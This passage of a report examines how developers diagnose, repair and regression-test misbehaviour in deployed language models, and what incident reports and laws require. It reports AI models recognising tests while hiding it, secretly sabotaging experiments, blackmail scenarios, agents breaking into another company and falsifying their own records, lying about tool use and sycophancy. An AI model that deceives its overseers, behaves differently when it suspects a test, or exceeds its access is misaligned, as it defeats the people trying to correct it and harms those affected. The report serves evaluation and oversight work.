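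That finding makes Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests more plausible. Kutasov and colleagues thought Claude had fallen back on stories from pretraining. But a match between a feature and a document does not prove that the document created the feature. There is still no clear public example of a developer using a warning from inside the model to prevent a fault from returning in a released model.

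### Checking a repair

Emergent misalignment can be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues gave 120 examples of secure code to a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. When they used 120 correct answers about health instead, the score fell to 0.5%.

The two repairs did almost equally well on these scores. But after longer repair training, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal levels either. More behavioral tests, rather than internal evidence, revealed these problems, which the main score had missed.

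Internal measurements could make such checks more thorough. If the toxic persona feature stays unusually active after a repair, or becomes active again when a prompt resembles the bad training data, engineers have a reason to keep testing. They should also check for features that the faulty training weakened, because a repair could suppress the toxic persona without restoring them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that training on bad advice had reduced the activity of several features related to helpful assistants, and that these features helped cause good behavior.

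The most useful check on production models so far is whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the employee. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, but the autoencoder described the scenario as "designed to manipulate me". A developer that treated this result as proof of a successful repair could be wrong, because the model might behave differently if it believed the threat was real.

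The researchers measured this awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. For comparison, they found it in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce the awareness.

A developer can use these results to identify which tests to distrust, but not to determine what the model would have done outside the test. Engineers could learn more by subtracting the direction for test awareness from the model's activations and counting how often the misbehavior returns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that such steering reduces signs of awareness in the activations and the written reasoning, so the experiment is feasible.

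### Costs and false readings

Internal tools are worth the extra effort only if they improve on the simpler method of changing a prompt and watching what happens. Karvonen and colleagues automated that simpler method. Their system finds an odd behavior, proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and samples 30 answers per edit. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers. After the system changed two misleading variable names, "max" and "min", to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

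A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the model under study. A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, needs training before use, and a new model may need a new autoencoder.

The same study helps explain why three internal tools had failed to improve an agent's predictions about such edits. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agent could have guessed most of the other information in the output from the transcript.

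Karvonen and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors that a prompt edit could explain, and they did not let the agent steer the model. Their result is therefore a strong argument for trying prompt edits first, but a weaker one against using internal tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as those about unspoken awareness of a test.

Simple methods have also done well in other comparisons. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. *Methodological disaster zone* discusses this result and the complaint that training the autoencoders is more art than science. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that ordinary language models can compete with specialized tools at finding differences between two models.

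The evidence is mixed. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the answers of different models and found larger differences at lower cost with sparse autoencoders than with two methods based on language models. Wang and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders had helped them make faster progress than simpler ways of studying activations did.

False readings are a more serious problem than cost, because a fluent explanation can lead an investigator to stop looking. In the Haiku 3.5 experiment, natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them, so an investigator who used only that layer would have missed the cause.

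A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately from descriptions that are almost entirely false. Its training begins with another model's guesses about what the activations mean. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B replaced those guesses with implausible statements. The trained autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true, and investigators need to confirm the description by editing the prompt, steering the model or checking the training data.

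## How the cases compare, and how a fix is tested

After a repair, a developer has to check that the fault is gone and that the next update doesn't bring it back. Companies have published much less about these checks than about what caused the faults. In the table, times run from the start of the fault to the first step that limited it, unless the entry gives other dates.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time to mitigation | Layer at fault | Evidence for the cause | Repair | Regression test announced |
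|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Expert testers, then users | 3 days to a prompt change, 5 to a full rollback | Post-training | Rollback of all changes at once | Rollback, later a sycophancy score in training | Sycophancy evaluations before release |
| Grok told to ignore critics, February 2025 | Users reading the prompt | Removed once users pointed it out | System prompt | Text of the instruction | Line deleted | None |
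| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users | A few hours | System prompt | xAI's statement, without the text | Edit reversed | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Users | 16 hours | Code that altered the prompt | Ablations, without published rates | Eleven instructions deleted | New checks before release, not described |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Users | About a week | Probably training | No such instruction in the prompt | Lines added to the prompt | None |
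| Claude's server bugs, 2025 | Users | 8, 9 and 30 days | Servers | Faults traced in code and routing | Rollbacks and corrected code | Continuous quality evaluations |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users | 4, 15 and 34 days | Harness and system prompt | Bug found in code, ablation of the prompt | Changes reversed or corrected | Broad evaluations of every prompt change |
| Goblin metaphors, 2025–26 | Users and staff | About 4 months from the first count | Post-training | Comparison of reward scores | Reward removed, data filtered | None, but new auditing tools |
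| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About 6 months to discover the earliest | Test environment and training | Reruns with edited evidence | Internet access suspended, training changed | New hacking exercises |

### What the cases have in common

Users or staff noticed the fault first in eight of the nine cases. In July 2025, Grok's account thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI identify problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The eight-of-nine count probably exaggerates how often tests fail, because a fault that a test catches before release rarely gets a postmortem. Anthropic's discovery during training that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer is one of the few exceptions.

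Many of the checks that found no problem did not measure the fault. GPT-4o did well on tests of mathematics and chat, but none of them tracked flattery, and Anthropic's first evaluations of Claude Code's length limit were too narrow to detect its effect. More tests would have helped in these cases, but not where the company had a warning and went ahead anyway. OpenAI went ahead despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic chose medium effort despite a known small loss of quality.

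Several faults appeared only when changes were combined, or overlapped so that nobody could match complaints to causes. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways. Engineers can instead test the complete release and, if it fails, remove each change in turn, which takes 11 tests for ten changes. They can then remove suspicious changes in pairs, because if either of two changes can cause the fault on its own, removing only one won't fix it.

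Some faults returned because the fix addressed only one cause of the behavior. xAI promised to review edits to Grok's prompt, but two months later a code update changed the prompt. OpenAI retired the personality behind the goblin metaphors, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Testing for the behavior itself can catch a fault whatever its cause, if engineers test the complete product.

### From a complaint to a regression test

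Suppose 40 users complain that a chatbot praised their bad business plans. Engineers save everything the model received in those conversations, including the system prompt and any memories. They then write versions of them in which the user is planning a novel or a diet, writes more curtly, or mentions the plan only in passing. Some versions should contain a good plan, so that a model can't pass by criticizing every plan.

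Next, engineers hold some conversations back from the people designing the repair. All versions of one complaint must go in the same set, or the held-back set will contain near copies of the examples used for the repair. Holding back a whole subject, such as medical decisions, is safer still, because a repair may work only on cases like those used to design it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on blackmail tests that resembled its training and much worse in unfamiliar situations.

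The engineers also need a grader, which for flattery will be a person or another model. Before seeing any results, they set a threshold, such as the failure rate that would block a release. They should also run the test on the faulty version, because a test that the faulty version passes is useless. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly recommends trying new test scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily.

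Finally, the test has to run after every change to the weights, prompt, harness or servers, and on every model the change affects. Anthropic wrote Claude Code's length limit for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company has since told its engineers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

### Why past failures are a narrow sample

Even a large collection of past failures can be a poor guide to how a new model will behave. OpenAI keeps one called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on these prompts with the rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT across three model updates. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the collection predicted the direction of the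 change in only 7 of them.

Three of the six misses concerned extremism. Tests on the collection showed no extremism failures in any version, although the rate in real use rose by a factor of 5.6 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The tests can also show a change in the wrong direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the collection but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in ChatGPT.

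Engineers chose these prompts because a model had failed on them, so they are unusual. As a regression test, they can show that a known fault has returned on the same prompts. Estimating how many users will encounter the fault requires a sample of ordinary conversations.

### How many samples a test needs

Because a model's answers vary, engineers have to compare failure rates rather than single answers. Suppose the old version fails at a rate of *p*₁ and the new one at *p*₂. The number of samples needed from each version is approximately

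*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Samples needed from each version |
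|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | About 330,000 |
| 0.005% | 0.01% | About 470,000 |

Small increases in the failure rate take a lot of testing to detect, and they can accumulate. If the rate rises by a tenth with each release, it will more than double after eight releases, even though each release will probably pass a comparison with the previous one. Engineers can catch the accumulated increase by also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version.

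The formula assumes independent samples, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If engineers sample each prompt *m* times and answers to the same prompt have correlation *ρ*, then *n* total samples give only as much precision as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With 47 prompts, 100 samples of each and a correlation of 0.05, the 4,700 answers are equivalent to about 790 independent ones. Adding new prompts would improve precision more than rerunning the same ones.

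A perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a product that handles a million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures daily.

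Many published tests are much smaller. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in their sabotage scenario. Under the kind of interval they used, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 16%.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Engineers can therefore rerun any failed test on fresh samples before they block a release.

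### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss failures and also flag good answers. If it catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers, the measured failure rate is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers. When the true failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the measured rate rises only from 0.95% to 1.40%. Detecting that change would take about 9,100 samples from each version, compared with 4,700 for a perfect grader, even though this grader is right more than 99% of the time.

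False alarms matter most when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good answers would produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues measured failure rates below 0.1% for 15 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior they tracked in GPT-5.4, so their graders must make fewer such mistakes than that. Some of the failures they counted could still be false alarms.

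Graders may also favor particular models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an OpenAI model to judge 15 models from four companies, and acknowledged that it might favor OpenAI's. When they switched to a second OpenAI model, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order, but this doesn't rule out a bias the two judges share. Anthropic took a better precaution for *Petri 2.0* by using judge models from three companies.

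### When the model recognizes the test

A model may behave well in a regression test only because it recognizes the test, and engineers would then wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize by showing transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations.

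The copies relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py", some of which engineers can remove. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about tests while working, so the researchers also examined the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the conversations. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, but in 0.12% of real conversations.

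A model does not always behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the suspicion had any effect, but the results are a reason not to assume that the failure rate must be higher in real use than in a test.

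### Automated audits

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets developers test many situations without writing each conversation by hand. A researcher describes a scenario in a short instruction. An auditor model simulates the user and the tools' results, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic used automated auditing agents for its reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri in its tests of Sonnet 4.5.

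In the 2026 version, two auditors ran each model through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored every transcript. To make the scenarios harder to recognize as tests, Anthropic rewrote them and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to revise implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested.

For greater realism, Anthropic had moved the opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some models missed those opportunities, so their scores for taking drastic action without being asked fell, although their behavior may not have improved. An engineer who makes a regression test more realistic should therefore check that the model still encounters the situation that caused the fault.

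Researchers have also measured realism by showing a judge an audit and a real conversation and asking which is real. The audit wins if the judge picks it, so a perfectly realistic audit would win half the time. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. This did not significantly change how often the models hacked. In audits for sycophancy, making only the user messages more natural did not help. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations.

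Petri's scores are suited to comparing two versions of a model on the same scenarios. They can't forecast how often a fault will occur after release, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behavior, a number that Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues developed a method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next answer, and a grader checks it for known kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to the model's real answers and compare the two rates.

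The team tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts after the release but before anyone had looked at the results.

| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
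|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this fault, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. A developer that relied on this forecast would have missed the return of a known fault, which a regression test should catch.

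Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors. When the researchers compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers across different sets of conversations, they calculated that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the simulation's software for generating answers was the main cause, and have since corrected it.

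Across three updates, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some faults are always hundreds of times more common than others, and even a forecast of no change would get those differences roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Warnings matter in those categories, but a developer can't know in advance which they will be.

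The same grader scored both the forecasts and the results, so its mistakes may also make the two agree more closely than the true rates do.

An advantage of the method is that its tests are hard to distinguish from real conversations. Copies of GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and earlier commands. Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the tools' results for OpenAI employees' sessions with Codex. At first, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulating model also had the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This is close to the ideal of 50%, but a realistic session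 does not guarantee an accurate forecast of how often agents misbehave.

Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. Sheahan and Carroll replaced the private data with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. They were far less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in conversations that old.

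WildChat also provides an indirect check on Petri. The two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that both may measure general quality, such as whether a model invents facts, so the agreement doesn't show that Petri predicts rare and serious misbehavior.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the model on real requests in the actual product, so the developer doesn't need to simulate them. In April 2026, Anthropic promised, among other things, to use such rollouts for Claude Code.

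The published results are discouraging so far. OpenAI's A/B test did not detect GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic's internal trials did not detect the harm done by its length limit. A larger or longer trial would probably not have helped either company without a better measure of the fault. Rare faults also require large trials. If a fault affects 5 in 100,000 conversations, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 470,000 graded conversations from each version.

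A rollout has one advantage over comparing a new model with last month's records. If the old and new versions run side by side, with users assigned at random, changes to the system prompt and other settings can affect both equally. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than they changed when the next model arrived, partly because OpenAI made such changes.

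## What a public incident account should record

The companies involved decided how much to publish about nearly all of these incidents, and they often left out the numbers outsiders would need to check a diagnosis. Laws in the European Union and the United States now require developers to report some incidents to governments, but these laws focus on death, injury and large-scale damage, and the American ones keep the reports confidential. An account that lets outsiders judge how a company traced and fixed a fault has to contain much more than the laws require.

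### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Cause required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under the code |
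| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | National market surveillance authority | The provider must investigate |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |

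The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, and that industry has criticized this.

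Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their developers must track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The article sets no specific deadline, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. In the July 2025 version, a first report is due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The code also calls for a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and their contributing factors, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

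Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems. The date matters little for the faults discussed here, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

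- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

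A report has to give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can comply without explaining why the model misbehaved. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these four definitions and the contents of the report. The main difference is its 72-hour deadline, which starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. The state office that will oversee the reports has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).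 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't require the developer to look for incidents. Anthropic took about six months to find its earliest break-in, and a 72-hour limit would not have shortened that time.

### Faults below the thresholds

Most publicly recorded misbehavior would not count as an incident under any of these laws. The table applies the current definitions to five cases, including some that happened before the laws took effect. Except for the California entry on the Hugging Face attack, the entries are likely readings of the laws rather than official decisions.

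| Case | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Only if it led to a death or another listed harm |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | No | Possibly, if they breached rules that protect fundamental rights |
| Claude Code's decline | No | No |
| Goblin metaphors | No | No |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | No, according to California | Possibly, if the harm to property was serious |

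The two approaches differ in how they would treat harm from sycophancy. Under the American definitions, even a death would probably not make a flattering chatbot reportable, because the model has neither escaped its developer's control nor put dozens of lives at risk in a single incident. Under the European definition, one death could be enough if the chatbot's answers led to it, even indirectly. Someone would still have to establish that link, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could easily have missed a case that met the definition.

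More surprisingly, the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Some of the agents had falsified their own records, which resembles the fourth kind of incident, but the law also requires evidence that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore discover that its agents had broken into another company and have no duty to report it under this law.

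SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves how much change is substantial, so an update like GPT-4o's might not require one. The report also concerns intended uses and catastrophic risks rather than changes in tone. It must give people a way to contact the developer, which they could use to complain.

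The public can also report critical safety incidents through a state website, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This works poorly for behavioral faults, which users usually notice first.

Lawmakers may lower the thresholds. In November 2026, California published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a 72-hour deadline, and three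 of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm.

A wider definition of an incident would help investigators learn from failures that nearly caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts these near misses as incidents, as safety researchers in other fields do, though it found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Under its definition, a developer would report a dangerous answer even if the user ignored it. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may give thousands of answers that could have hurt someone. A regulator could not usefully read a separate report on each, so developers would need to group such answers by fault and report how often each fault occurs.

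### Proposals for better reports

Several groups have proposed standard contents for reports, mostly to make incidents easier to compare or investigate. The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025. It lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Seven are mandatory. The EU wants its Article 73 reports to align with this framework, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

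A common reporting format lets governments count similar incidents across countries, but it is of limited use for tracing a cause because much of the information describes the harm and its setting. For example, an official could fill in the mandatory fields for the GPT-4o incident from news reports without learning anything about the model's reward signals.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from flaws instead of harm, and defines a flaw broadly enough to include any behavior that violates a developer's explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Sycophancy would qualify because it violates OpenAI's Model Spec.

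One proposal is a standard flaw report that anyone can submit. It would include details such as the system's version, the session in which the flaw appeared, how common it is and which policy it violates. Developers would run a channel for these reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A shared center would pass reports to other companies whose models might have the same flaw. Software companies already handle security bugs in a similar way.

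Many of the complaints about Claude and ChatGPT would have been more useful as flaw reports. Anthropic could have used the session and date to see that complaints clustered on particular servers or in sessions left idle. But outsiders can usually describe only the symptom, so even a perfect flaw report about goblins would not have mentioned the Nerdy reward that caused them.

For agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose what developers should keep for investigators. They divide possible causes into those in the system, such as its training data; those in its context, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

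- activity logs, including the prompts, the agent's chain of thought and its actions
- documentation of the system and access to it
- information about the tools the agent used

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police shows why this matters. Anthropic blamed persistence, which would be a cause in the system. The exercise's instructions might have encouraged the model to submit the form, which would be a cause in the context, or the model might have misunderstood them. The log would show what the model had read and written before submitting the form. Investigators with access to the model could rerun the task under different instructions. Information about its browsing tool would show whether the software had a safeguard that should have stopped the submission.

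Such logs can be sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep some of them and release them only when investigators ask. This works only if someone is entitled to request them. METR saw transcripts at OpenAI under terms the company had agreed to. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that an investigative safety board could analyze the root causes of significant AI incidents.

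Aviation has the best-known model for such a board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of airlines and manufacturers. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, containing facts but no conclusion about the cause, and takes a year or more to determine the probable cause. If Anthropic had followed this practice, its account of July 30, 2026, would have reported the open internet connection and the models' actions but left out the explanation that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. That explanation was not yet established, and Anthropic abandoned much of it six weeks later.

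### Eight fields for a public account

These proposals and the cases suggest a short list of what a company should publish about a behavioral fault:

- Versions and dates: which weights, system prompt, harness and servers were in use, when each changed, and when the company first received a warning. Grok's published prompt was misleading in July 2025 because other code had added instructions to it.
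- Prevalence: how often the fault occurred, out of how many answers, conversations or users, and how the company counted.
- Reproduction steps: prompts and settings that produce the fault, with the number of runs and the number of failures.
- Evidence for and against each candidate cause, including causes the company rejected and tests it did not run.
- Confidence in each cause, and what result would change the company's mind.
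- Repair: what the company changed, separating temporary measures from changes to the cause.
- Regression test: how the company will detect a recurrence, what score would block a release, and the results for later models.
- Later corrections: what the company got wrong in earlier versions of the account, with dates.

How common a fault appears depends on what is counted. Anthropic's routing error at first affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests but eventually reached about 30% of Claude Code users, so the first figure alone would make the fault look trivial. The denominator should also include only cases where the fault could occur. For the Claude Code deletion bug, that would be sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

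The field for causes matters most for judging a diagnosis, but it is easy to fill in badly because supporting evidence alone can make almost any explanation look convincing. If a company says that a new reward caused a fault, it should also report whether the fault existed before the reward, whether it appeared in models trained without the reward, and what happened when engineers removed the reward. The company can write "We did not test this" where that is true, so that other researchers know which experiment to try and readers don't mistake a guess for a result.

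A company doesn't need to write all this about every complaint. A fault such as mentioning goblins too often might take half a page, while a break-in could justify a long report and an outside investigation. The same fields work for both, since even a short account can include a rate, a tested cause and a date.

### The form filled in for GPT-4o

OpenAI's two posts about the April 2025 update were unusually open for their time. The middle column uses those posts and the company's later system cards, leaving out what journalists learned from employees.

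| Field | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | Dates of the release, the prompt change and the rollback | Full system prompts and version identifiers; when staff first raised concerns |
| Prevalence | Nothing | The share of answers that were sycophantic before, during and after the update |
| Reproduction steps | A description of the behavior | Prompts, settings and failure rates |
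| Evidence on causes | Suspicions about the thumbs signal, memory and the combined changes | Results with each change removed |
| Confidence | Phrases such as "may have played a part" | A separate judgment for each cause |
| Repair | Prompt change and rollback; later, a sycophancy score in GPT-5's training | Whether OpenAI removed the thumbs signal or only gave it less weight |
| Regression test | A promise in May and scores for GPT-5 in August | The prompts, the score that would block a release, and results for later models |
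| Later corrections | A fuller account on May 2 | Why the two posts describe the use of thumbs data differently |

The empty entry for prevalence is the most serious gap. Georgetown Law cited OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them received an answer that encouraged a dangerous decision, that would be 50,000 people, but at one in 10 million it would be 50. Screenshots on social media are consistent with either number, so readers could not tell whether such answers were rare or common enough to be a public health problem.

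OpenAI could have estimated the rate of sycophantic answers without any new training. It could have taken a random sample of answers from before, during and after the update and had people or another model grade them for sycophancy. Even a rough figure would have provided a baseline for comparing later models.

OpenAI could also have published reproduction steps with little effort. A few dozen invented prompts, with the number of sycophantic answers from the model before and after the update, would have let outsiders run the same prompts on later models and compare the results. Once OpenAI withdrew the update, nobody outside the company could test that version themselves.

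The evidence on causes would have taken more work. OpenAI came close to a proper entry for memory because it reported evidence both for and against memory as a cause. It named fresher data as part of the update but did not say whether any evidence implicated it or ruled it out. OpenAI could reasonably have added a full set of ablations weeks later, in an amended account.

Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI told people that an answer they had received might have reinforced harmful emotions or impulsive plans, which these fields don't cover. Prevalence should be measured by user as well as by answer, because a company that can identify the people who received the worst answers can warn them directly. A warning would matter far more to someone who had stopped taking medication than an explanation of reward signals would. But identifying these people would require the company to examine private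 conversations, which users might not welcome.

### Legal exposure and candor

The most serious objection to detailed accounts is that a lab's opponents can use them in court. Eight states are suing OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, and a company facing such a suit has good reason not to write that it ignored a warning. Its lawyers may prefer a vague account, or none, to a candid one.

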